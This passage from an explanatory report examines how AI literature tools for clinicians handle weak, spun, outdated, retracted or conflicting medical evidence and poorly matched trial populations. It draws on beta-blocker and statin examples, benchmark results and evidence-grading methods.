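| Search results, ten abstracts per query | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.31 |
| Abstracts of all the included studies | 3.16 | 2.79 | 2.58 |
| The same abstracts with their findings reversed | 1.01 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Abstracts improved the conclusions, but the highest score was only 3.17. When the researchers reversed the claims in every abstract, all seven models wrote conclusions based on the false findings and scored lower than they had with the title alone. This is a harsh test, since a literature tool is supposed to report the findings in its sources, but it suggests that a model's training offers little protection against a wrong study. That protection would be most useful when no other study exists to contradict the wrong one.

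MedMeta provides less evidence than MedEvidence about topics with few or weak studies, because Ha and colleagues don't break down the scores by certainty of evidence. They also kept only meta-analyses that had an explicit conclusion and that Gemini Flash 2.5 judged possible to infer from the abstracts. This probably removed many with unclear results. The AI judges' scores correlated well with those of nine human annotators, but the annotators were pharmacists, biologists and biohealth graduates, not physicians.

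### When a tool should decline to answer

If the retrieved studies don't address the question, a tool can abstain by stating that the available evidence does not allow an answer. MedEvidence partly tests whether models notice this problem. For the "insufficient data" questions, the annotators supplied related studies that didn't answer the question, such as studies that compared the right treatments but did not measure the outcome. The models did better on these than on the "uncertain effect" questions, but not as well as when one treatment was clearly better. They were also given "insufficient data" as an answer option, a hint that a clinician's question doesn't contain.

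Some passages support only part of an answer. *CLADE* (2026) distinguishes passages that name the specific answer from those that name only its broader family and those that mention neither. Suppose a doctor asks which disease a drug treats, and the retrieved paper mentions only "inflammatory bowel disease". A model might answer "Crohn's disease", one of several diseases in that family, and cite the paper. The citation looks fine because the paper is accurate and relevant, but the paper doesn't support the specific claim. The model could instead give the broader answer and state that the source was no more specific.

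Adding retrieved text can also increase errors. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, more of GPT-4o's responses contained a false statement with retrieval than without it. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether retrieval also made the model more confident when it was wrong. Either way, readers may be more confident in a false statement that has a citation, because it looks better supported.

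Researchers have proposed several ways to make tools abstain at the right time. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) argues that abstention should be the default unless the evidence is specific enough and the question is of a familiar kind. Its method gives each question an "energy" score, answers if the score is low, and abstains or refers the question to a person if it is high. This could catch questions outside the tool's field, but it seems less suited to novel questions that look ordinary. For example, a question about colchicine or misoprostol for constipation resembles many that published studies answer.

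*KnowGuard* (2025) is meant for cases that unfold over several rounds of questions. Before abstaining, it uses a medical knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) to look for specific missing evidence instead of relying on an overall confidence score. This could make a refusal more useful. For example, a clinician who learns that the answer depends on kidney function can order a test for it.

How readily a tool should abstain depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *b* the benefit of a right answer, *h* the harm of a wrong one and *c* the cost of a refusal. Answering is better on average when:

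p > (h − c) / (b + h)

Suppose a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. If refusing did no harm, the tool should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. But refusing does some harm, because the clinician still has to decide and may fall back on memory or a worse source. If that harm is as large as the good a right answer does, the threshold drops to 60%. Nobody can measure these harms and benefits exactly, but the threshold should clearly be higher for a question about a chemotherapy dose than for one about a cream for a mild rash.

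Refusals can lower a tool's ratings, so companies have a reason to avoid them. UpToDate Expert AI declined 19% of the queries in the NYU study, which probably lowered its ratings a good deal.

When evidence is weak, a tool can often describe it and its limits instead of answering confidently or refusing to answer. Trip Database, a search engine for clinical evidence, is testing a scoring system that rates the strength of the evidence separately from the quality of the answer. Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) gives the example of an answer about salicylic acid that scored only 1 for evidence strength but 3 for quality. The answer explained the relevant chemistry and acknowledged that there was little direct comparative evidence.

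### Abstracts that oversell a result

Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. The abstract of the small stroke trial could state that the drug "halved strokes" and omit the interval, which would appear only in the full article. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. Spin is a particular problem for tools that search only abstracts.

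In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether spin in abstracts misleads language models. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials whose main results were not statistically significant, each paired with a version that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. In one trial, 400 women with advanced breast cancer took treatment A or B. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The original abstract concludes that A was "at least as effective" as B, with results "slightly favoring" A. The rewritten one concludes that A was "not more effective".

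Twenty-two models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, their ratings were 3.38 points higher for abstracts with spin. In an earlier study, human experts rated the spun versions of the same abstracts only 0.71 points higher.

Many of the models could recognise spin when asked about it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts, and the average for all models was 67%. Yet even models with more than 80% accuracy were more influenced by spin than the experts were. Spin also carried over into the plain-language summaries that the models wrote. Three of the models rated the benefit 2.47 to 4.32 points higher in summaries based on spun abstracts.

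When Yun and colleagues asked the models to check for spin before rating the treatment, the gap fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. The improvement was smaller in a follow-up test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, where GPT-4o had written the neutral versions and the initial gap was only 1.99 points. Clinicians can try something similar by asking a tool whether a study's conclusion matches the result for its main outcome before asking what the study means for treatment.

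Part of the gap may come from the rewritten abstracts. "Not more effective" is too strong for the breast cancer trial, since the interval runs from a 26% lower rate of progression to a 14% higher one. A low rating based on that wording could be too pessimistic. But the experts read the same wording, so it doesn't explain why the models reacted so much more strongly. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

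Software can also look for particular kinds of spin, such as outcome switching, in which authors replace a disappointing main outcome with a more favourable one. Ajdovec and colleagues used small open models to check whether the outcome reported in a paper matched the trial's main outcome. A majority vote of three models was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, but a program that always answered "different" would have been right for about 79%. About a quarter of the pairs labelled as matches by the vote were really different, so a switched outcome could go unnoticed.

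### Automatic evidence grades

OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade gives a letter grade to the research behind an answer. OpenEvidence (2026) acknowledges in its July announcement that AI systems gloss over differences in quality when they summarise several sources, and calls the feature "a starting point". Chief executive Daniel Nadler explains the method in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The software first checks whether the question is suitable for grading. It then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance, and weighs the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly they apply to the question.

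| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews or well-run prospective cohorts, or current evidence-based guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limits, such as modest sample sizes, stand-in outcomes or moderate imprecision |
| C | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limits |
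| D | Case reports, laboratory and animal research, or reasoning from how a drug works |
| U | The software could not assign a grade |

The method builds on GRADE, but an A does not necessarily mean high certainty. A strong guideline recommendation can receive an A, even though most of the strongest recommendations for heart attacks rely on moderate or low-quality evidence. A well-run cohort study can also receive an A if it is the best achievable design, whereas GRADE traditionally starts by rating such evidence as low certainty.

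The small stroke trial might get a B, because that grade's description includes both "modest sample sizes" and "moderate imprecision". A clinician could then read "moderate evidence" beside a result that ranges from a large benefit to some harm. The software also grades only the papers its search retrieved. If the search misses a large trial that found no benefit, the remaining studies may agree and earn a better grade than they should. GRADE raters usually work from a systematic review, which makes such a gap less likely.

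No independent test of EvidenceGrade seems to have appeared yet. The closest evidence comes from studies of a narrower task, judging the risk of bias in randomised trials. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models agreed with Cochrane's overall judgement 57.5% of the time for the effect of being assigned to a treatment and 70% of the time for the effect of following it. Models seem to do better with explicit checklists. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* cites earlier work in which accuracy exceeded 85% on a simpler checklist.

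BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* notes that GRADE requires judgement at each step, and that two people can reasonably reach different ratings from the same evidence. A fair test of EvidenceGrade would therefore compare how much it disagrees with human raters to how much they disagree with one another. It should also include many questions with weak evidence, because a feature that gave nearly everything an A or a B could still score well on questions from well-studied fields.

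In *GUIDE* (2026), a system for developing guidelines, two AI agents separately rate the certainty of the evidence, and human experts decide if the ratings differ. A doctor with a patient waiting can't call in a panel of experts, but a literature tool could run two ratings and show when they conflict. Two similar models may make the same mistake, so agreement between them would be only weak reassurance.

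### Signs of thin evidence in an answer

A clinician can often tell from the answer itself that the evidence is thin, with or without a letter grade:

- It gives a percentage reduction but no number of patients or events. "Reduced strokes by 50%" could mean 6 strokes against 12.
- It describes a difference as "not significant" and then treats the two treatments as equivalent, without giving the interval.
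- Some of its references are about one treatment and some about the other, but none compares the two.
- It explains why a drug ought to work where a trial result should be. Such explanations are easy to write for almost any drug, including those that later failed in trials.
- Its conclusion is narrower than its sources, for example when the answer names one disease and the cited paper discusses a whole family.
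- Several of its references describe the same patients. A trial, its five-year follow-up and a review that includes only that trial make three links but one study.

Words such as "may" and "suggests" are less useful as a sign, because many models use them even when the evidence is strong.

A long reference list can also be misleading, especially for questions about risk factors or side effects. Researchers can now use AI to produce formulaic papers from large public datasets, such as the American health survey NHANES and the US database of reported drug side effects. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes a study by Spick and colleagues of papers based on 36 health and biomedical datasets. Nine of the datasets appeared to be likely targets for this practice. The researchers estimated that about 11,577 more papers used these nine in 2025 than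 earlier trends predicted, roughly half of all the papers based on them that year. These papers pass peer review and appear in the indexes that literature tools search. Ten papers based on the same survey draw on overlapping groups of people, so the number of separate studies matters more than the number of papers listed.

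## When the retrieved studies are outdated, retracted or in conflict

Even when a question has been well studied, a tool can answer it wrongly if its search returns a study that later trials have overturned or that the journal has retracted. The table separates four such situations because a tool needs different information to handle each.

| Situation | What the tool needs to know | Is it in the passage? |
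|---|---|---|
| Better studies have replaced an older one | Which later studies asked the same question, and whether they are stronger | No, because the authors couldn't describe trials that nobody had run yet |
| A new edition has replaced a guideline | That the same organisation has issued a later version | Not in the old edition. The new one may mention it, but perhaps in a different passage |
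| A journal has retracted a paper | The paper's current status | Sometimes. Publishers and PubMed add a notice to the record, but copies of the text may lack it |
| Current studies disagree | What each one found, and how their patients, treatments and outcomes differ | Only in part, because each passage gives one side |

Old trials and old guidelines can both be superseded, but only guidelines are officially replaced by a new version. Nobody publishes a notice when better trials make an older one obsolete.

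Guidance on a single disease can be both outdated and in conflict. Chen (2026), in *ARCagent*, describes the guidelines on ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). The British guideline body NICE used to recommend graded exercise therapy, which increases activity in fixed steps. Its current guideline advises against this therapy and against using cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy, as a primary treatment. The German institute IQWiG appraised the same major trial differently from NICE and reported a short-term benefit from the talking therapy. A tool should therefore set aside the old NICE guideline but show the current one alongside the German report.

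### Why searches return old evidence

Similarity scores ignore dates unless engineers add them. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a limit from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit is almost equally similar to both versions, so the scores don't show which one is in force. Two editions of a guideline that recommend different doses of the same drug would cause the same problem.

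Old findings also appear more often in the index. A trial from the 1980s has had decades to be described in reviews, textbooks and the introductions of other papers, and any of these can fill a place in the list of retrieved passages. Ranking papers by citation count makes this worse, since a trial published last month has hardly any citations.

New trials and retraction notices take time to reach a search tool. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) notes that the research assistants Elicit and Consensus search indexes that draw on catalogues such as Semantic Scholar and PubMed. A trial or notice therefore has to reach the catalogue first and then the tool's index.

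Finally, when the retrieved text contradicts an answer the model learned in training, the model may keep its answer or adopt the one in the text. In the MedMeta experiment, models followed the retrieved abstracts even when researchers had reversed the findings in every one. A clinician can't count on either behaviour, and following the text is harmful when the retrieved study is the outdated source.

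### How quickly the answers change

In 2007, Shojania and colleagues found signs that 7% of systematic reviews were already out of date on publication, and 11% within two years of the end of the reviewers' search, according to *Assessment of publication time in Campbell systematic reviews*. Reviews in busy fields age faster, and *Systematic online living evidence summaries* (2023) cites an estimate that they stay current for a median of just under three years. It also reports that half of Cochrane's reviews came out more than two years after their protocol, the published plan for the review.

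An out-of-date review may still be correct. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (2018) followed 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010, 43% of which had been updated by June 2017. Among 204 updates with a main meta-analysis, only eight changed their conclusion, though more than half had added no new trials to that analysis. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites earlier estimates that 3% to 9% of updates change the results or conclusions.

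Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found a much higher share. They collected Cochrane abstracts from 2000 to 2024 and used a language model to turn each one into a question and a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Of 1,535 questions that reviewers had examined more than once, 512 (33%) had changed verdict. In 2011, for example, reviewers wanted larger trials before judging whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help, though perhaps only slightly. The share is higher partly because Vladika and colleagues compared up to nine versions of a review and counted shifts like this one, which might not change what a doctor does.

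The team then put the 512 questions to eight models without a search step. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers, which Vladika and colleagues interpret as reliance on old knowledge. But random guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce the outdated one a third of the time. Most of these models seem to have learned little about the questions in training, and only a few, such as GPT-4o (39%) and DeepSeek-V3 (41%), leaned towards the old answers.

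Other results from the study support the team's explanation better. On the full set of 16,501 questions, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. Older reviews also appeared far more often than newer ones in the public training data of one model, OLMo 2. When the team added the first abstract from a PubMed search to the prompt, the F1 scores of five models rose by 3 to 16 points, but none got above 42 out of 100. Adding one abstract is a very basic form of retrieval, and that abstract could even come from the old version of the review.

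Newer models do better on guidelines. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 721 questions about recommendations that changed between guideline editions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong options and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, chose the outdated one 27.1% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff, so a model may know a recent guideline poorly even if the guideline was in its training data.

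Search tools didn't reliably help. In this part of the study, GPT-5 scored 79.7% alone, 85.3% with the ToolUniverse toolkit and 76.6% with Biomni, another toolkit. GPT-4.1's score changed by only about a point either way. In one failure, the system found the right guideline, but the model answered wrongly after a web search added other documents. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflict between the sources, although we can't tell from one example how common this is. Their questions also named the year of the guideline, which clinicians seldom do, so a real search may have less information to work with.

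### When retrieved abstracts contradict each other

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, tried to measure the harm that conflicting sources do. They took 1,476 medicines from the Australian regulator's consumer leaflets and asked six standard questions about each, such as whether the HIV drug abacavir has side effects. They treated the leaflet's text as the correct answer. For each question, they searched PubMed for abstracts from 1975 to 2025 and kept up to 20, spread across the years, favouring the most cited in each year. The search found no abstracts for about a quarter of the medicines.

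To find contradictions, software paired sentences on similar subjects from different abstracts, and a classifier estimated how likely each pair was to conflict. Five models then answered from five abstracts at a time, which were either the most similar to the question, the least contradictory or the most contradictory. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the leaflet on a scale from 0 to 1.

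| Model | Most similar | Least contradictory | Most contradictory | Fall from most similar to most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 | 4% |
| Gemma-3 (270 million parameters) | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 14% |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 | 14% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 20% |

Javadi and colleagues report an average fall in scores of 18.2%, but their scores show a fall of about 12%. Contradiction probably explains only part of the fall, because scores also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts. Those abstracts may have been less relevant to the question, or older, since the "most similar" ranking also favoured recent papers. Comparing scores for the least and most contradictory abstracts isolates the effect of contradiction better, and these differ by only about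 4%.

Word overlap is also a poor measure of clinical correctness, because an answer can share most of its words with the leaflet and still get the dose wrong. The study shows that the choice of abstracts affects small models' answers, but it provides little evidence about how often contradictions lead to harmful advice.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers that errors or misconduct have made unreliable, and the notice usually appears on the paper's official record. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* (2025), from the MSK Library at a New York cancer hospital, reports that both the publisher and PubMed had clearly marked a breast cancer paper that its journal retracted that May.

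Without a record of the retraction, models can rarely tell that a paper has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They made the opposite mistake only 55 times when given the full text of 34,070 valid papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 retracted or questioned papers and never mentioned the retractions or concerns.

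Tools that search do better, but not reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five tasks right for eight papers. Three tools designed for researchers (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) didn't get all five right for any paper. Depending on the tool, overviews and article lists included the retracted paper without a warning in two to eight of the 15 cases.

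Labenbacher and colleagues analysed OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health. It performed well on topic overviews but poorly when they asked it to identify retracted papers. A good overview therefore doesn't prove that a tool checks for retractions, since the tool may have left out a retracted paper for another reason. Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools reliably.

Products vary widely in how often they use retracted papers. *MIT Technology Review* asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers, and beSpacific reports that Elicit referred to 5 of them, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA to 17. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers. Most of these tests date from 2025, and the companies may have added retraction checks since.

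### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen, and doctors have given them to heart attack survivors for decades. A doctor might ask whether a survivor whose heart still pumps normally needs one. Cardiologists usually measure pumping by the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out, and call it preserved at 50% or above.

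The older trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack, reviewed in *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026), look convincing. In one, 7.2% of patients on propranolol died, compared with 9.8% on placebo. In another, 14.4% of patients on timolol had a second heart attack, compared with 20.1% on placebo. A meta-analysis from the late 1990s found a 23% reduction in deaths.

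If a search favoured these papers, the tool would write that long-term beta-blockers cut deaths after a heart attack by about a quarter. Every reference would be real and support the sentence. But these trials took place before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries and prescribed statins. Patients now usually keep more of their heart muscle and have a lower risk of dying, so there are fewer deaths for a beta-blocker to prevent.

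The table shows the main results from 2024 and 2025. A hazard ratio below 1 favours beta-blockers.

| Trial or pooled analysis | Patients | Ejection fraction | Events counted | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI | 5,020 | 50% or more | Death, heart attack | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| REBOOT | 8,438 | Above 40% | Death, heart attack, hospital stay for heart failure | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) |
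| BETAMI-DANBLOCK | 5,574 | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, heart failure, unplanned artery procedure, stroke, dangerous heart rhythm | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |
| Pooled, five trials | 17,801 | 50% or more | Death, heart attack, heart failure | 0.97 (0.87–1.07) |
| Pooled, four trials | 1,885 | 40–49% | Death, heart attack, heart failure | 0.75 (0.58–0.97) |

The beta blocker trials REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK seem to conflict. According to *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (2026), part of the reason may be that BETAMI-DANBLOCK counted more types of events, which gave beta blockers more ways to show a benefit. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* (2026) attributes the benefit mainly to fewer heart attacks.

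Averaging the two trials would hide the most useful information, which is that the benefit may depend on ejection fraction. With the usual meta-analysis weights, the combined hazard ratio is 0.92 (interval 0.84 to 1.02), which looks like a small, uncertain benefit for everyone. The pooled analyses used individual records to group patients by ejection fraction, and found little or no benefit at 50% or above and a substantial one at 40–49%. Some of this difference could still be chance. If beta-blockers worked equally well in both groups, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. Cosentino and colleagues want more evidence on the 40–49% group before guidelines change.

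Guidelines don't settle the question either. The 2025 American guideline gives its strongest recommendation to starting a beta-blocker within 24 hours in all patients who can safely take one, whatever their ejection fraction. Its panel had seen REDUCE-AMI but not the later trials. A 2026 European heart failure guideline, described by Cosentino and colleagues, recommends beta-blockers at an ejection fraction below 50% for patients with heart failure or pre-heart failure (an abnormal heart with no symptoms yet). It doesn't cover the doctor's patient, whose ejection fraction is preserved. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, argues that guidelines should drop routine long-term use when the ejection fraction is preserved. Jernberg was a REDUCE-AMI investigator, but the pooled result supports the argument. He would keep beta-blockers for patients below 50%, and thinks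 they may also help those with angina, fast heart rhythms or high blood pressure that first-choice drugs don't control.

Stopping a beta-blocker is a separate question from starting one. Researchers in the ABYSS trial could not rule out that stopping was meaningfully worse than continuing, while those in SMART-DECISION found stopping acceptable. Together, the two trials gave a hazard ratio of 1.09 for stopping, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.24, just inside the limit of 1.25 that the researchers had set in advance.

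A good answer to the doctor's question could read:

> If the ejection fraction is 50% or more and the patient has no other reason to take a beta-blocker, routine treatment probably has little or no effect on death, heart attack or heart failure (five randomised trials, 17,801 patients, hazard ratio 0.97, 95% interval 0.87–1.07). Older trials found about a quarter fewer deaths with beta-blockers, but they predate modern treatment. The 2025 American guideline still recommends starting a beta-blocker, but its panel had seen only the first of the large new trials. At 40–49%, beta-blockers may help, and a 2026 European guideline recommends them for patients in this range who have heart failure or pre-heart failure. These trials don't show whether a patient who already takes one should stop.

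### What each remedy costs

A date filter, the simplest remedy, would hide some of the best evidence for the patients who most need treatment. Limiting the search to the last ten years would remove the propranolol and timolol trials, but also CAPRICORN, a 2001 trial of the beta-blocker carvedilol in patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The benefit for these patients is well established, and the recent trials left them out. Researchers are unlikely to repeat the older trials because they would have to withhold a drug that saves lives.

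Recency weighting lowers the scores of old papers without removing them. In Javadi and colleagues' ranking, the date counts for 30% of the score. A simplified version is:

score = 0.7 × relevance + 0.3 × recency

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest paper to 1 for the newest. The oldest trial, with a relevance of 0.8, scores 0.56. The newest paper, with a relevance of only 0.5, scores 0.65, even if it is a much weaker study.

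One such paper on beta-blockers is *Exploring the Impact of Beta-Blockers Post-Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a meta-analysis from June 2025. It reports 27% lower odds of death with beta-blockers in patients with preserved ejection fraction. Thirteen of its 16 studies were observational, so doctors may have withheld the drug from sicker patients. It came out five months before the pooled analysis of 17,801 patients, so a recency score would barely separate the two. Giving extra weight to randomised trials would help if the software can recognise them.

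Linking old guidelines to their replacements avoids some of these problems. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes VersionRAG, which tracks document versions and correctly answered 90% of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for plain retrieval, though this was not a medical test. Guan and colleagues used a language model to link editions of 3,411 guidelines, so much of the work can be automated. A literature tool still has to keep the old editions to answer whether a treatment in 2018 followed the advice of the time. Links between editions also don't identify outdated trials, or a current guideline that has fallen behind the evidence.

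Retraction checks take little effort, since software can look up each paper in a retraction database just before answering. Deciding whether to remove a retracted paper or label it is harder. Labenbacher and colleagues accept either for research tools but prefer labels for general ones, because people sometimes need to read about a retracted study. One of their 15 papers was a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet, which was retracted over flaws in the randomisation. A corrected analysis published in 2018 reached similar conclusions, so a tool that deleted the first version could lose a usable result. A lookup also won't catch a meta-analysis that includes a retracted trial, unless someone has flagged the meta-analysis too.

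*Dead Science Walking* proposes a way to score tools on this:

retraction-aware score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all papers cited as support)

An answer with one such paper among ten citations scores 0.9. That looks reassuring, but the whole recommendation might depend on the one paper.

A tool must detect disagreement before it can show it. Chen's ME/CFS system uses a list of four known conflicts between guidelines. If a question contains a trigger phrase and the retrieved passages support different sides, the software instructs the model to present both and name their sources. An AI grader scored the system higher than the same model without retrieval, both on questions about conflicts (92.5% to 87.6%) and across all questions (95.3% to 91.1%). But three medical graduate students who rated answers without knowing which system wrote them gave the system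 93.6% and the plain model 94.1%, so the overall improvement may not be real.

Someone also has to maintain the list, which covers only one disease. When no trigger phrase appears, the software ranks passages about conflicts lower, so a doctor who doesn't know about a dispute may never see it. Showing both sides can also mislead if the answer gives them equal space. For example, an answer that gave equal space to the propranolol trial and the 2025 pooled analysis would mislead if it didn't explain how heart attack treatment had changed in between.

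## Judging whether the evidence fits the patient

An 84-year-old woman with advanced kidney disease takes nine medicines a day and has never had a heart attack or stroke. Her doctor asks a literature tool whether a statin, the usual drug for lowering cholesterol, would help her. Many large trials have tested statins, so the tool can easily produce a confident, well-referenced answer. But few people in those trials were over 75, and many trials excluded people with kidney disease as advanced as hers.

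Indirectness is one of the GRADE system's reasons for lowering certainty in evidence. It matters when the patient differs from the trial participants in a way that could plausibly change the treatment's effect. Living in another country probably doesn't change how a statin works, but failing kidneys might. The same trials can therefore give high certainty about a 60-year-old with healthy kidneys and only moderate or low certainty about a woman whose kidneys are failing. The outcomes may also differ from the ones she cares about, if the trials counted heart attacks and she mainly wants to keep living at home.

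### How often trials leave such patients out

*Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* (He, Morales and Guthrie, 2020) collected 50 studies that applied the eligibility criteria of published trials to ordinary patients. Across 305 trials, the median trial would have excluded 77.1% of patients with the condition being treated.

| Condition | Trials | Median share of patients excluded |
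|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 17 | 96.0% |
| High cholesterol, no heart disease yet | 4 | 85.9% |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 51 | 84.3% |
| High blood pressure | 22 | 83.0% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 7 | 81.7% |
| Heart failure | 25 | 65.0% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 4 | 34.9% |

Many of these excluded patients had milder disease. Where the criteria were clear, the most common one was disease severity (81% of trials), which usually selected people with worse or less well-controlled disease. Other illnesses came next (68%), then age (49%). The more reliable comparisons gave a lower average exclusion rate, 59.9%, but most of the 50 studies applied only some of each trial's rules, which makes their figures too low.

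Kidney disease is a particularly common reason for exclusion. Colombijn, Idema and colleagues (2024), in *Representation of Patients With Chronic Kidney Disease in Clinical Trials*, reviewed 1,194 trials of drugs that protect the heart and blood vessels, with more than two million participants. Of these trials, 74% excluded at least some kidney patients, and the share had risen from 66% to 79% since 2000. Only 13% reported results for kidney patients, and only 2% reported results for people with an eGFR below 30. eGFR is a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, and about 100 is normal in a young adult. Suppose the woman's eGFR is 25. The only cholesterol treatment with reported results for people at that level was a statin combined with a second drug, ezetimibe, so even the closest evidence is about a different treatment.

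Her age is a problem too, but her long medicine list may be less of one. According to *Lipid‐Lowering Trials Are Not Representative of Patients Managed in Clinical Practice*, a third of large cholesterol-drug trials excluded people over 75, and only 11% of participants were over that age. About half of the participants had at least two chronic diseases, and no trial listed taking many medicines as a reason to exclude someone.

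Later trials of some other drugs have included a larger share of older people. *Evidence on SGLT2 Inhibitors' Efficacy in Older and Frail Patients* covers a group of diabetes drugs that doctors now also use for heart failure. People aged 75 or over made up 6% and 9% of participants in two early trials, but more than 40% in two later trials on a type of heart failure that mostly affects older people.

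Readers often can't tell who took part in a trial. *Clinical drug trials in general practice* found that only 40% of trial articles described participants' other illnesses and about 20% described their other medicines. A tool can't report these details if the article omits them.

### Extrapolating to patients outside the trials

The doctor still has to decide whether to extrapolate from the trials or set them aside. One argument for extrapolating is that many exclusions have little to do with whether the drug works, so a lack of results for the excluded patients is not a sign that it fails. Colombijn and colleagues judged that 72% of the trials excluded more kidney patients than safety required. Among trials of drugs that needed no dose change for weak kidneys, 63% still excluded some of these patients. The researchers suggest practical reasons, such as the trouble of adjusting doses.

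People with kidney disease have more heart attacks and strokes than other people, so a drug that prevents the same fraction of these events would help more of them. More than 90% of kidney patients already take drugs to protect the heart and blood vessels, and a doctor who insisted on direct evidence instead of extrapolating would have to stop many of those prescriptions.

The main argument against extrapolating to patients with failing kidneys is that the drugs may not reduce their risk by the same fraction. As the kidneys fail, the main dangers shift from fatty blockages in the arteries towards stiffened artery walls, abnormal heart rhythms and sudden death, which the usual drugs may not prevent. In the beta-blocker trials, the benefit also seemed to depend on the patient's condition. The drugs seemed to help heart attack survivors whose hearts pumped slightly weakly but not those whose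 hearts pumped normally. A shorter life expectancy also leaves less time to benefit.

Trials can make harm look rarer than it would be in frail patients. *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events* compared drug trials with the health records of 2.3 million people in Wales. In 12 of 21 conditions, trial participants had fewer serious adverse events, which include hospital stays and deaths, than expected for ordinary patients of the same age and sex. Most of these events have nothing to do with the trial drug, so the comparison shows that participants were healthier, not how often the drug causes side effects. Healthier people often tolerate drugs better.

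Extrapolation is safest when the patient has the same disease process as the participants and differs mainly in age. It is riskier when another illness changes the cause of the events or how the body clears the drug. The woman's kidney disease is therefore a better reason for doubt than her age of 84. A good answer would still give her doctor an estimate, but label it as an extrapolation and rate it as less certain than the trial results.

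### From a relative reduction to one patient's decision

Trials often report a relative reduction, such as "25% fewer heart attacks". What a patient gains also depends on baseline risk, the chance of the event without treatment:

absolute reduction = baseline risk × relative reduction

number needed to treat = 1 / absolute reduction

The number needed to treat is how many people have to take the drug for one of them to avoid an event. If the baseline risk is 20%, a 25% relative reduction prevents 5 events per 100 people, so the number needed to treat is 20. If the baseline risk is 4%, the same drug prevents 1 event per 100 people, so the number is 100.

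Suppose the drug also causes serious bleeding in 2 of every 100 people, and that a bleed is as bad as the event the drug prevents. In the first two rows of the table, the first patient gains on average and the second loses. The other rows show what could happen to an older patient with weak kidneys.

| Patient | Baseline risk | Relative reduction | Prevented per 100 | Number needed to treat | Harmed per 100 | Net result per 100 |
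|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
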